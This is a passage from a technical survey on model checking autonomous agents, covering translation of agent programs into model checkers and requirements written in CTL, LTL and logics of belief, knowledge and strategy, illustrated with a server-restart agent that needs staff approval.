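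This kind of check examines what the agent decides, given what it believes. *Verifying autonomous systems* defends this approach by comparing agents with people. We usually regard someone as acting safely if they consider all the information they have and choose the safest option they can see, even if the information turns out to be wrong. The approach also separates accidents from deliberate violations. If a fault in the messaging system sends the restart agent an approval that nobody gave, the agent is in s₃ and has followed its rules. In s₅, it restarts the server although it has no record of an approval.

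The comparison makes sense for deciding what to fix, but the server goes down in both cases. Luckcuck notes that checks of an agent's decisions assume its sensors are correct, and recommends monitoring the running system as well.

### Writing the model by hand

The restart model is written by hand, as most small examples are. An engineer can write such a model before any code exists, include only the details needed to check the requirement, and choose any model checker. For an LLM agent, writing the model by hand may be the only option, because no readable program contains the rules the agent uses to choose its actions.

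The main risk is that the model and the program differ. Suppose the engineer had modelled the first version of the restart agent, before the programmer added the timeout. The model would have had no s₅, and the check would have kept passing after the real agent became unsafe. Somebody has to update the model whenever the program changes, and the check does not detect a missed update.

Writing and updating models by hand also takes time, so researchers have looked for ways to get the model from the agent's program automatically.

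### Translating the agent's program

Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) translated programs in AgentSpeak, a language for BDI agents, into Promela, the input language of the model checker Spin. An AgentSpeak agent can collect any number of beliefs, goals and messages, but Spin requires a fixed limit for each, so they defined a finite version of the language, AgentSpeak(F).

*Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, a later account by Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, explains how the translation works. The engineer sets the maximum number of beliefs, unhandled events, plans in progress, waiting actions and stored messages. If the agent exceeds a limit during the search, the check stops with an error. This matters because a tool that silently dropped the extra beliefs would be checking a different agent.

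Promela has no text strings, so the translator replaces each name in the program with a number. Beliefs, events and messages go into queues. Each plan becomes a procedure that carries out one step at a time, and a loop reproduces the way an AgentSpeak agent runs:

1. Read the next message.
2. Compare the current percepts with the agent's beliefs, add what is new and delete what is no longer perceived.
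3. Take the oldest unhandled event and look for a plan that responds to it and whose conditions are true.
4. Carry out one step of one plan in progress, taking the plans in turn.

The user models the agents' environment by writing a separate process that reads their actions and changes their percepts. The translation is therefore automatic only for the agents.

Translation ensures that the model changes when the program does, but the translator can contain mistakes. It is in effect a second definition of what AgentSpeak programs do, and if it differs from the language's own definition, Spin checks a model that behaves differently from the real agent. Each new agent language also needs a new translator.

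*Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2025) presents a way to reduce the first problem. vGOAL is a variant of GOAL, another language for BDI agents. The tool builds the graph of states with the same code that updates the agents' states when the program runs normally. It expands each state into all the states that can follow, and stops along a branch when the agents have achieved their goals. It then writes the finished graph for NuSMV, a model checker that accepts requirements in CTL, so the translator has to copy the graph correctly but does not have to reproduce the meaning of the language.

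They tested the tool on a logistics system with one, two or three robots, in 30 scenarios. Building the graph took most of the time, so they concentrated on that. An improved version stores the successors of each state instead of recomputing them when the search returns to it. The time needed to build the graph had been proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of states, and is now proportional to the number of states alone. The number of states also levelled off as they added goals, and they have yet to work out why.

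These results are promising but narrow. Yang and Holvoet report the improvement as a rate of growth, not in minutes, and a single system with at most three robots is little evidence about larger teams. Their check for progress is also fairly weak. It establishes that at least one error-free path leads to the end of the task, but the robots may never finish on other paths.

### Running the program inside the model checker

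The third route does without a separate model of the agent. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2004) took a step towards it when they translated AgentSpeak into Java and used Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker that works on Java programs directly. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends JPF to a range of agent languages. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, describe it as several layers of software:

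- The top layer is the agent's program, in a BDI language such as Gwendolen.
- An interpreter for that language carries out the program. Its authors build it from a Java toolkit called the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), which supplies beliefs, plans, intentions and common rules for updating them.
- A controller runs each agent for one cycle of reasoning at a time and then checks the requirement.
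- All of this runs on JPF's virtual machine, a program that executes Java code. Unlike an ordinary virtual machine, it can save a state, return to it later and try a different choice.
- JPF's virtual machine is itself a Java program, so it runs on an ordinary one.

When the agent's program reaches a point where several things could happen, AJPF explores one, backs up and explores the next. The satellite and search-robot checks used this tool, as did checks on an agent that flies a pilotless aircraft.

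AJPF is slow because each step by the agent involves many Java instructions, and JPF's virtual machine runs each one slowly. Dennis and colleagues compared AJPF with the two AgentSpeak translations by checking the same requirement on a program for two robots that collect and burn rubbish on a 5 × 5 grid.

| Method | States | Time | States per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak translated into Promela, checked by Spin | 333,413 | 65 seconds | about 5,100 |
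| AgentSpeak translated into Java, checked by JPF | 236,946 | 18 hours | about 3.7 |
| Gwendolen program, checked by AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours | about 0.7 |

Spin searched 14 times as many states as AJPF in about a five-hundredth of the time. The comparison is rough because JPF changed a good deal between the experiments, but no plausible difference in versions would explain a gap that large.

The number of states in the last row is small partly by design. Dennis and colleagues marked stretches of code that cannot affect the agents' interaction, and AJPF runs straight through these without looking for alternatives. It also ignores variables such as counters when it compares states, so it doesn't repeat work for two states that differ only in a counter. It normally checks the requirement once per reasoning cycle, not after every internal step. All three measures reduce the number of states but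 do little to reduce the time each state takes.

In return, nobody has to update a separate model of the agent whenever its program changes. Supporting another language also takes fairly little work. Dennis and colleagues needed about two weeks to write an AIL interpreter for GOAL and one week for a simpler language, SAAPL. They could then check a system in which agents written in GOAL, SAAPL and Gwendolen worked together.

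Even when the checker runs the real program, the agent's surroundings are still a model, which somebody has to write in Java. If the agents normally run on several computers, the engineer has to imitate this within one program. The check covers the AIL interpreter, so if an agent runs on another GOAL interpreter in service, the result carries over only if both treat the program in the same way. Dennis and colleagues implemented a slightly different version of GOAL from the published one and did not prove the two equivalent.

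Spin's speed is a decisive advantage when an engineer wants to check many versions of a design in an afternoon. For a finished program that controls something expensive, removing one source of error may justify nine hours of computer time.

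## Writing requirements in computation tree logic

The model describes what the restart agent can do, but the engineer also has to state what it should do, in a language precise enough for a model checker to read. For agents built before language models, that language was often computation tree logic (CTL).

CTL is a language for writing requirements, and model checking is a procedure for deciding whether a model meets them.

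CTL and model checking can each be used without the other. Vardi (2008) recounts in *From Church and Prior to PSL* that Queille and Sifakis did their model checking with a logic by Leslie Lamport, which had one operator for "possible" and another for "inevitable". Other researchers have used CTL without model checking, to generate programs from requirements. But a study that checks a model of an agent against CTL formulas is a model-checking study, so a survey that listed CTL as a separate method would count it twice.

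### How CTL formulas work

A CTL formula is true or false at a state, and it can describe the tree of possible futures that branches from that state. The simplest formulas are the facts that label the states, such as *waiting*. Engineers combine them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ⇒ (if–then).

To describe the future, they add a pair of letters. The first is A, "on every path from here", or E, "on some path from here". The second is X (next), F (now or at some later point), G (always from now on) or U (until). Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, a set of course slides, reprints a textbook definition with two kinds of formula. If *p* is a basic fact, *f* and *g* are formulas about states, and *h* is a formula about a path, the grammar is:

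- *f* ::= true | *p* | ¬*f* | *f* ∧ *g* | E*h* | A*h*
- *h* ::= X*f* | *f* U *g*

The vertical bars separate the permitted forms. F and G do not appear because they are abbreviations. EF *f* stands for E[true U *f*], AF *f* for A[true U *f*], AG *f* for ¬EF ¬*f*, and EG *f* for ¬AF ¬*f*.

In CTL, every time operator must come directly after an A or an E. So AG EF *idle* is a CTL formula, but AG F *idle* is not, because the F has no A or E of its own. A(F *restart* ∧ F *done*) is not one either, because the ∧ joins two formulas about paths, which CTL does not allow.

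The table gives the meaning of the eight pairs at a state s of a Kripke structure. The states along a path from s are x₀ = s, x₁, x₂ and so on. Every example is true in the restart model.

| Formula | True at s if | Plain reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX *f* | *f* is true in every state that can come next | *f* must be true next | AX *approved* at s₂ |
| EX *f* | *f* is true in at least one state that can come next | *f* may be true next | EX *approved* at s₁ |
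| AF *f* | every path from s has some xᵢ where *f* is true | *f* is inevitable | AF *done* at s₂ |
| EF *f* | some path from s has some xᵢ where *f* is true | *f* is possible | EF *restart* at s₀ |
| AG *f* | *f* is true at every xᵢ on every path from s | *f* is always true, whatever happens | AG ¬(*waiting* ∧ *restart*) at s₀ |
| EG *f* | some path from s has *f* true at every xᵢ | *f* can stay true forever | EG *waiting* at s₁ |
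| A[*f* U *g*] | every path from s has some xⱼ where *g* is true, and *f* is true at every earlier xᵢ | *g* is inevitable, and *f* is true until then | A[*approved* U *done*] at s₂ |
| E[*f* U *g*] | some path from s has such an xⱼ | *g* is possible with *f* true until then | E[¬*approved* U *restart*] at s₀ |

The present counts as part of the future, so AF *f* is true at any state where *f* is true. The last example describes the agent's fault, which is that it can reach a restart from s₀ through s₁ and s₅ without ever having approval.

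### Three requirements for the restart agent

The owner of the server might want the agent to meet three requirements, each of which should be true at s₀:

- **R1:** AG(*restart* ⇒ *approved*)
- **R2:** AG(*waiting* ⇒ AF *done*)
- **R3:** AG EF *idle*

R1 is a safety property requiring that the agent never restart the server without an approval on record. An agent that never restarts anything would satisfy it. Since *approved* records only that an approval exists, R1 also allows a restart based on a late reply to an earlier request.

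R2 is a liveness property. It requires that whenever the agent is waiting for permission, it eventually finishes the job, whatever the staff and the timer do. R2 sets no deadline, so a restart after any delay, however long, would satisfy it.

R1 and R2 can conflict because, in this model, the agent can finish the job only by restarting the server. If nobody answers the request, R2 requires a restart that R1 forbids. The programmer's timeout lets the agent finish without an answer, which violates R1. Removing the timeout would satisfy R1 but violate R2 whenever the staff don't answer. Both requirements can hold only if somebody always answers or the agent has another way to finish, such as handing the problem to a second member of staff. It is better to find this conflict while writing the formulas than after an outage.

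In R3, EF *idle* means that the agent has some way to return to watching, and AG requires this at every state the agent can reach. For the owner, this guarantees that the agent can always return, but not that it will. An agent that waits forever for an approval still satisfies R3, because the approval could arrive at any moment. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, gives a similar everyday requirement, that a system can recover from any fault.

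R3 can pass by accident when the model's environment is unrestricted, because the only way back to *idle* may depend on an event that never happens in reality. The same problem can affect any requirement that something is possible.

### Reusable patterns

Requirements that are simple in English can be hard to write as formulas. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, give the example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between when someone calls it and when it opens its doors there. In linear temporal logic (LTL), this requirement takes five nested "until" operators. They argue that unfamiliar notation is a primary reason developers have been slow to adopt model checking, and propose a catalogue of ready-made formulas as a remedy.

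To find out whether a short catalogue of patterns would be enough, Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 requirements from at least 35 sources and found that 92% fitted one of their patterns. The figure is encouraging, though they did the classification themselves and some of the requirements came from student projects on Dwyer's course. They list application areas including communication protocols, avionics and databases, but not software agents.

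The first three formulas below come from the catalogue's website, Specification Patterns. The fourth is the form of R3.

| Pattern | Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | AG ¬P | P never happens | The agent never deletes a backup |
| Response | AG(P ⇒ AF S) | Whenever P happens, S inevitably follows | A request for permission leads to a finished job (R2) |
| Precedence | A[¬P W S] | P does not happen before S has happened | The customer-service agent issues no refund before it looks up the policy |
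| Action that stays possible | AG EF P | Whatever has happened so far, P can still happen | The agent can return to watching (R3) |

W is a weaker form of "until" that doesn't require S ever to happen, so a customer-service agent that neither looks up the policy nor issues a refund satisfies the requirement. CTL has no W operator, so A[¬P W S] is shorthand for ¬E[¬S U (P ∧ ¬S)], which means that no path reaches P before S holds.

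The precedence formula restricts P only until the first S. If the restart agent had to satisfy A[¬*restart* W *approved*] from s₀, a single approval would permit every later restart. The engineer can apply the pattern to each request separately by writing AG(*waiting* ⇒ A[¬*restart* W *approved*]). The website has versions of each pattern that start or stop at chosen events, for requirements that apply only to part of a run.

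*Specification Checking*, a set of lecture slides, compares this catalogue with an older classification by Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, which groups requirements by the form of their formulas. The slides recommend grouping them by meaning instead, so engineers don't have to start by reasoning about a formula's structure.

None of the eight patterns that Dwyer and colleagues describe covers the requirement that an action always stay possible. They wanted each pattern to work in several languages, including LTL, which cannot express this requirement.

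### What LTL and CTL cannot express

LTL has the same time operators as CTL but no A or E. *Modalities for Model Checking* (Emerson and Lei, 1985) describes each LTL formula as having an implicit "for all possible futures" in front of it. An engineer can turn R1 and R2 into equivalent LTL formulas by deleting each A.

| Requirement | CTL | LTL |
|---|---|---|
| R1, no restart without approval | AG(*restart* ⇒ *approved*) | G(*restart* ⇒ *approved*) |
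| R2, every request leads to a finished job | AG(*waiting* ⇒ AF *done*) | G(*waiting* ⇒ F *done*) |
| R3, the agent can always return to watching | AG EF *idle* | None |
| The server is eventually up for good | None | FG *up* |

Deleting the path quantifiers from R3 gives GF *idle*, which means that every run visits *idle* infinitely often. This requirement is stronger than R3, as Randour explains with a similar formula in *Computation tree logic*. A run that waits forever in s₁ violates GF *idle*, but the model still satisfies R3.

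No other LTL formula expresses R3 either. *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited* (Emerson and Halpern, 1986) proves this for EF *p* with a two-state structure that also works for R3. Suppose an agent is stuck in state a and can either stay there or move to state b, where it is idle and remains so. R3 is true at a. Removing the step from a to b makes R3 false, because the agent can then only stay in a forever. But that path was already in the first structure, so an LTL formula that was true on all the original paths is still true on the one that remains, and therefore does not express R3.

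Farzan's slides also compare two vending machines. After a customer pays, the first machine enters a state from which it can deliver either soda or beer. The second makes that choice at payment, entering either a state that leads only to soda or one that leads only to beer. Both machines produce the same visible sequences, so no LTL formula can distinguish them. The CTL formula AG(*pay* ⇒ AX(EX *soda* ∧ EX *beer*)) is true only of the first. In an agent, the same difference could separate a program that can still change its plan from one that is already committed to it.

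The server requirement in the last row of the table shows a limit of CTL. FG *up* means that on every run, the server is eventually up and stays up. The obvious translation into CTL is AF AG *up*, but this is a different requirement. Consider a server that is waiting for one final upgrade:

| State | Fact true there | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| t₀ | up | t₀ (no upgrade yet), t₁ (the upgrade begins) |
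| t₁ | none (the server is down) | t₂ (the upgrade finishes) |
| t₂ | up | t₂ |

FG *up* is true at t₀ because the server either stays up forever, if the upgrade never comes, or goes down once for the upgrade and then stays up. AF AG *up* is false at t₀. It requires every run to reach a state from which the server can't go down, and the run that stays in t₀ forever never reaches such a state, because the upgrade could always begin at the next step.

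To prove that no translation of FG ¬*p* into CTL works, Emerson and Halpern built two series of structures. Each structure in the first series has a path on which *p* is true infinitely often, and its partner in the second has no such path. They showed that no CTL formula of length *i* or less can distinguish the two structures in the *i*th pair. A CTL formula for "some path has *p* infinitely often" would have some fixed length, so it couldn't distinguish the structures in the pair with that number. Since FG ¬*p* is the negation of that property, CTL can't express it either.

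Browne, Clarke and Grumberg (1988) proved that if a formula in the richer logic CTL* can distinguish two finite Kripke structures, some CTL formula can too. CTL's limitation is therefore only that it lacks a single formula that works for every such pair.

In CTL*, an A or an E can precede any combination of time operators, so CTL* can express everything that CTL and LTL can. An engineer could also write AG EF *idle* ∧ A(FG *up*), which neither CTL nor LTL can express. Researchers who study agents have also added operators for belief, knowledge, strategy and probability to logics in this family.

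### The debate over branching and linear time

Since about 1980, computer scientists have argued about whether to write requirements in linear-time or branching-time logic. Requirements in a linear-time logic such as LTL are about single runs, while those in a branching-time logic such as CTL are about the tree of possible runs.

Requirements are hard to write partly because ordinary words such as "always" don't settle whether a claim is about one execution or all possible executions. In a note on his 1980 paper *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'*, Lamport recalls a seminar at Stanford in the late 1970s where Pnueli's logic left people "very confused". In that logic, something is not always true exactly when it is eventually false. In CTL, the negation of AG *p* is EF ¬*p*, which means only that *p* might become false.

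Lamport concluded that linear time was better for concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. According to Emerson and Halpern, one of his main reasons was fairness, the assumption that a process that keeps getting the chance to run will eventually run. R2 needs a similar assumption, that the restart agent's timer works, to exclude the run that stays in s₁ forever. In LTL, an engineer can write it into the requirement:

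G(*waiting* ⇒ F ¬*waiting*) ⇒ G(*waiting* ⇒ F *done*)

In the model, every request leads to a finished job on every run where no wait lasts forever. CTL has no general way to include an assumption about individual runs in a formula, although an engineer can give a CTL model checker some fairness assumptions separately.

Emerson and Halpern replied that Lamport had compared only two particular logics, and that a richer branching logic such as CTL* can express fairness. But they conceded that linear time was generally adequate for checking a finished program, because engineers usually care about what happens on every run, and they considered its simplicity a strength.

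But they saw several advantages in branching time. Checking a model generally took less computation, at least for the logics they had in mind. A branching formula can also state that a requirement fails on *some* run, which an LTL formula cannot. This second advantage matters less in practice than in theory, because an engineer can check an LTL formula and see whether the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates it. This method doesn't help with R3, where "some path" comes inside "every path".

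Their best argument concerns choices a program should have. They describe a process that serves a keyboard and may either wait forever if nobody types, or receive a character and ask to process it. A correct design must allow both. The natural linear requirement is that on every run, the process either waits forever or eventually asks. But a faulty process that always asks would also satisfy this requirement. To rule it out, we need a branching formula that includes EG for the wait and EF for the request.

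Most objections to CTL concern its use in practice. Vardi (2001), in *Branching vs. Linear Time*, called CTL, then the dominant language in industry, "unintuitive and hard to use". He also objected that it does not suit reasoning about a system one component at a time and is incompatible with methods that combine formal checks and simulation. A simulation, like a working agent, produces one run at a time. A monitor watching the agent can catch a violation of R1 but not of R3, because a single run doesn't show what else could have happened.

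Vardi's later history describes how the chipmaker Intel chose a language for writing requirements. Several of its design projects were using model checking by 1995, and the engineers found that CTL could not express enough. Intel moved to linear languages, first one called FSL and then ForSpec, which it released in 2000. LTL was also too limited, so Vardi, who helped design ForSpec, proposed two extensions, but Intel turned both down because it expected its engineers to find them too difficult. It settled on LTL with regular expressions, a notation for patterns in sequences. An industry committee later adopted ForSpec's main features in a standard called PSL, which is also based on LTL but has a branching-time extension.

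This is useful evidence from practice, but it concerns hardware engineers, who mainly complained about what CTL could express, not how hard it was to read. PSL's success is even weaker evidence, since Vardi himself writes that business considerations ultimately decide what such committees do.

For most requirements, the choice between CTL and LTL may matter less than the debate suggests, because Dwyer and colleagues' patterns have versions in both logics and covered 92% of the requirements in the survey. People tend to write requirements their tools can check, so the survey could understate the demand for requirements like R3. For an agent, LTL seems the better default when the engineer also wants to monitor the requirement in service, and CTL is necessary when the requirement is that the agent can always recover, return or stop.

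### Formulas that pass for the wrong reason

A common mistake is to write EF where AF is needed, partly because "the agent can finish the job" might mean either that it might finish or that it will. Suppose the engineer had written R2 as AG(*waiting* ⇒ EF *done*). The restart model satisfies this formula, because a waiting agent always has some way to finish. An agent that usually ignored its requests would also satisfy it, provided that it could finish one eventually. Yang and Holvoet used this weaker kind of progress check on logistics robots.

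Combining E with ⇒ causes a similar problem. An engineer who wants to confirm that an approved restart is possible might write EF(*restart* ⇒ *approved*). An if–then statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent isn't restarting anything at s₀, so the formula is true before the agent does anything. The correct formula is EF(*restart* ∧ *approved*).

The same feature of if–then statements can make the result of a correctly written requirement misleading. If the engineer accidentally leaves out the transitions into s₃ and s₅, the agent in the model can never restart the server, and R1 passes because its condition, *restart*, never occurs. Logicians call such a pass vacuous. The owner may mistake it for proof that the agent asks before it acts.

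To expose the problem, the engineer also checks EF *restart*. If it is false, no restart is reachable, and the pass for R1 is uninformative. In the complete model it is true, and the path s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃ shows an approved restart. An engineer using LTL can check G ¬*restart* instead. Failure is the desired result, because the counterexample is a run that contains a restart.

A more general test is to replace the part of the formula that should matter with "false" and check again. R1 becomes AG(*restart* ⇒ false), which means the agent never restarts. If this stronger formula also passes, *approved* made no difference to the result. Software can make these replacements automatically. Orna Kupferman and Vardi published work on detecting vacuity in 1999.

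A requirement written from a ready-made pattern can still pass vacuously. Dwyer and colleagues point out that a requirement limited to part of a run is true if that part never occurs. For example, a rule about what the agent must do between a security alert and the all-clear passes in any model that has no alerts.

Assumptions can have the same effect. An engineer who wants to assume a working timer might copy the LTL formula for R2 into CTL by adding an A to each operator:

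AG(*waiting* ⇒ AF ¬*waiting*) ⇒ AG(*waiting* ⇒ AF *done*)

The first half now means that every wait ends on *all* runs, rather than selecting the runs on which every wait ends. It is false in this model because of the loop at s₁, so the whole formula is true, and would be true even if the agent never finished a job. Checking the first half on its own reveals the mistake, because that check fails.

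## Requirements about beliefs, knowledge, strategies and probabilities

Before language models, research on agents most often checked requirements about time. Abu Bakar and Selamat counted 47 works that checked temporal properties, 23 that checked what agents know, and 10 that checked their beliefs, desires and intentions. Their tables also list four works on strategies and three on probabilities. The groups overlap. The table for knowledge lists 30 references, not 23, and 19 of them also appear under temporal properties, so researchers usually studied knowledge together with time.

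R1 forbids the restart agent from restarting the server without an approval on record, but the record could be wrong. The owner may want the agent to restart the server only when it *knows* that the member of staff has approved, or may want a guarantee that the staff *can* stop a restart. Plain CTL has operators for time but not for knowledge or ability. An engineer could add a basic fact such as *knows_approved* and label by hand the states where it is true, but any mistake in those labels would carry over into the result. Researchers therefore added operators for knowledge and ability to temporal logic, so that a model checker can work out the labels from the model.

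### Beliefs and intentions as possible worlds

Suppose the agent gets no response from a server and can't tell whether the server has crashed or the network link has failed. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) represents this uncertainty by a set of possible worlds, each of which is a tree with one past and many possible futures. The worlds that the agent considers possible at a given moment are its belief-accessible worlds. In this example, the server has crashed in some of them and the link has failed in others. The branches within each tree instead represent the choices still open to the agent.

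The formula BEL(φ) is true in a world at a given time if φ is true at that time in every world that is belief-accessible from there. If a server has crashed in some of an agent's belief-accessible worlds and is running in others, the agent believes neither that the server has crashed nor that it is running.

GOAL(φ) and INTEND(φ) have the same definition, with goal-accessible and intention-accessible worlds in place of belief-accessible ones. (Later authors often say "desire-accessible". Rao and Georgeff preferred "goal" for mutually consistent desires that the agent believes it can achieve.) Every belief-accessible world must have a goal-accessible counterpart, a pruned copy that contains only futures the agent wants. Every goal-accessible world must likewise have an intention-accessible counterpart, a pruned copy that contains only the futures the agent has committed to trying.

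If pruned copies were the only goal-accessible worlds, an agent that wants a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt would also have pain as a goal, since the filling hurts in every copy. Rao and Georgeff avoid this by also allowing goal-accessible worlds that match none of the worlds the agent believes possible. In one of these the filling is painless, so pain is not true in all goal-accessible worlds and is not a goal.

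With these operators, an engineer can specify how stubborn an agent should be. In the notation of the previous section, Rao and Georgeff's condition for "blind" commitment to finishing a job is:

INTEND(AF *done*) ⇒ A[INTEND(AF *done*) W BEL(*done*)]

A blindly committed agent that intends the job to get done, whatever happens, must keep this intention until it believes the job is done. For example, it keeps trying to restart a server that somebody has removed from the building. A "single-minded" agent may also give up when it no longer believes success is possible. The engineer writes this by replacing BEL(*done*) with BEL(*done*) ∨ ¬BEL(EF *done*). An "open-minded" agent may give up when finishing the job is no longer one of its goals, for instance because the owner has cancelled it.

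Rao and Georgeff proved that a blindly committed agent inevitably comes to believe that it has succeeded. They assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, and this agent may drop its intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so it must eventually believe this. The proof doesn't depend on what the agent does in the meantime. They concede that this makes the theorem less useful than one would like, and they also prove a version for single-minded agents that act only on their intentions and don't lose the relevant beliefs along the way. To show that an agent actually succeeds, they must also assume that its beliefs are true, including beliefs about the future, and they admit that real agents often can't meet this standard.

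The logic also idealizes agents by assuming that each one believes all logical truths and everything that follows from its beliefs, which no real program does.

### Checking a model against BDI formulas

A theorem about all blindly committed agents doesn't show whether a particular agent is blindly committed. Rao and Georgeff (1993) therefore turned to model checking in *A Model-Theoretic Approach to the Verification of Situated Reasoning Systems* and obtained the encouraging running times mentioned earlier. However, La Torre and Parlato (2020) point out in *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities* that the fast algorithm requires each world to have only finitely many points in time, so it can handle a decision tree but not an agent that watches a server indefinitely.

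La Torre and Parlato removed the restriction. They describe each possible world by a Kripke structure, which can loop forever, and use finite automata to keep track of which worlds are accessible after each sequence of events. Their example is a robot that fetches beer and answers the door. It is uncertain about two facts, whether there is beer in the refrigerator and whether there is a person at the door, so it starts with four belief-accessible worlds. If it finds the refrigerator empty, the two worlds with beer cease to be accessible. The model satisfies the requirement that whenever the robot believes there is beer, it has some way to bring one back:

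AG(BEL(*beer*) ⇒ EF *bring*)

To check such a formula, their algorithm combines all the worlds and automata into one graph with separate arrows for time and for belief. It then treats BEL(φ) much like AX φ, but follows the belief arrows instead of the time arrows.

The combined graph can be enormous. With *n* worlds of up to *m* states each, it may need *n* × *m*ⁿ combinations, even before counting the states of the automata. Four worlds of three states give at most 324, but ten independent yes-or-no facts would require 1,024 worlds. La Torre and Parlato proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm as fast as those for plain CTL almost certainly doesn't exist. The bound on combinations is a worst case, and most of them never occur for the robot because its four belief worlds differ only in their labels and always move in step. A prototype checked each of a few small examples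 based on the robot in under a second, which is too little evidence to judge its performance on a real agent.

In the late 1990s, Massimo Benerecetti, Fausto Giunchiglia and Luciano Serafini took a different approach with multi-agent temporal logic (MATL), which adds operators for beliefs, desires and intentions to CTL. They use one finite-state machine for the system as an outside observer sees it and another for the system as an agent A believes it to be. In the observer's machine, "A believes that the server is down" is a basic fact. The model checker decides where it is true by checking the matching states of the machine for A's beliefs. If a requirement mentions what A believes about B's beliefs, the engineer must add another machine. Abu Bakar and Selamat describe a later proposal by Benerecetti and Alessandro Cimatti to use MATL for BDI requirements.

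All of these methods use branching time, but not all work on agents used CTL. The property language of AJPF, the tool that runs BDI programs inside a model checker, adds operators for belief, goals and intentions to LTL. In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster give an example in which agent *a* must believe infinitely often that it has reached its destination, written GF B*ₐ reached*(*destination*).

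AJPF treats B*ₐ f* as true if *f* follows from the agent's current beliefs by the rules of the agent's programming language, and doesn't use possible worlds. After each step of the program, AJPF records whether each belief and goal in the requirement is true. It labels a Kripke structure with these values and then checks the structure as usual.

Bordini and colleagues had already defined the operators similarly for AgentSpeak. An agent believes a fact if the fact is in its belief base, and intends a goal if one of its plans in progress, including suspended ones, is meant to achieve it. Its desires are its intentions plus any goals still waiting for a plan.

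One check of a program for two rubbish-clearing robots shows how a belief can be out of date. The expected property was that whenever the collecting robot believed there was rubbish at its own position, there would eventually be rubbish at the incinerator. The model checker found a run in which this was false. The collector had dropped the last piece at the incinerator, and the second robot burned it before the collector updated its beliefs. The collector therefore briefly believed in rubbish that no longer existed, and no more rubbish ever reached the incinerator. The error was in the requirement rather than the program. A requirement about the real rubbish alone would not have revealed this gap between the collector's belief and the facts.

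Engineers can express less with this approach. AJPF's belief operator applies only to basic facts, so BEL(EF *done*), which the definition of a single-minded agent needs, is not a legal formula. In return, the engineer does not have to invent accessible worlds, and the agent does not automatically believe every logical truth.

### What an agent knows

Unlike beliefs, knowledge can't be false. The usual definition of knowledge in model checking comes from interpreted systems, models in which each agent has a local state containing everything it can observe or remember. A global state consists of one local state for each agent and one for the environment. Two global states look the same to an agent if its local state is the same in both.

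The formula K*ᵢ* φ, "agent *i* knows φ", is true in a global state if φ is true in every reachable global state that looks the same to *i*. The present state is one of these, so an agent can only know what is true.

A is the restart agent and S is the member of staff. S may approve a request by sending a message, which may take any amount of time or never arrive. The fact *given* means that S has approved the request.

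| State | S's local state | A's local state | *given* | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₀ | not approved | no reply | false | k₀, k₁ |
| k₁ | approved | no reply | true | k₁, k₂ |
| k₂ | approved | reply received | true | k₂ |

In k₁, S has approved but A doesn't know it, because k₀ looks the same to A. In k₂, A has a reply, and no other reachable state looks the same to A, so K_A *given* is true.

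S can't distinguish k₁ from k₂, so even after the message arrives, S doesn't know that A knows, and K_S K_A *given* is false. A receipt from A would fix this, but then A wouldn't know whether the receipt had arrived.

CTL with K operators is known as CTLK. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, traces the model checker MCMAS to work on this logic by Alessio Lomuscio and colleagues. At first they translated the model and the requirement into formulas without time or knowledge and gave these to a general-purpose solver. MCMAS instead takes a description of the agents and their environment in its own language, ISPL, and evaluates the requirement from the inside outwards. Suppose the owner wants A always to have some way of finding out about an approval:

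AG(*given* ⇒ EF K_A *given*)

1. MCMAS finds the reachable states, which are k₀, k₁ and k₂.
2. It finds those where *given* is false, which is only k₀.
3. It adds every reachable state that A can't distinguish from these. This gives k₀ and k₁, the states where K_A *given* is false, so K_A *given* is true only in k₂.
4. It now treats K_A *given* as an ordinary label and evaluates the rest as plain CTL. Every state can reach k₂, so the requirement is true.

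With AF in place of EF the requirement would be false, because the message might never arrive.

An agent's knowledge can change even if nobody modifies the agent. The table omits the fourth combination of local states, in which A has received a reply but S has not approved. If a fault in the messaging system made this state, k₃, reachable, A could not distinguish it from k₂. A would then no longer know in k₂ that S has approved, even though S has. A rule that A may restart only when it knows that S has approved would therefore forbid every restart. To restart under this rule, A would need a way to distinguish the two states, such as a signature on the message that the fault can't produce.

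### What a group can bring about

The CTL formula EF *off* is true even if only the agent can switch itself off. An owner who wants to be able to stop the agent needs a stronger requirement. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) in 1997 to express such requirements.

In an ATL model, every agent chooses an action in each state, and the combination of actions determines the next state. A strategy is a rule that selects an action based on what has happened so far. For a group C, the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F φ is true if the members of C have strategies that make φ true at some point on every resulting run, whatever the other agents do. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ work the same way. CTL is the special case in which C is either empty, which corresponds to A, or contains every agent, which corresponds to E.

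In the restart model, EG ¬*restart* is true at s₁ because the agent can wait there forever. But ⟨⟨*staff*⟩⟩G ¬*restart* is false there because, although the staff can refuse to answer, they don't control the timer. If the programmer removes the timeout, the second formula becomes true. To require that the owner can always stop the agent, an engineer would write AG ⟨⟨*owner*⟩⟩F *off*.

If every agent sees the whole state, checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. But real agents see only part of the state, which affects both the results and how long checking takes. Suppose an agent needs a two-digit code to unlock a server and doesn't know the code. For each possible code, some action opens the lock, so ⟨⟨*agent*⟩⟩F *open* is true under the ordinary definition. This is misleading because the strategy uses information that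 the agent lacks.

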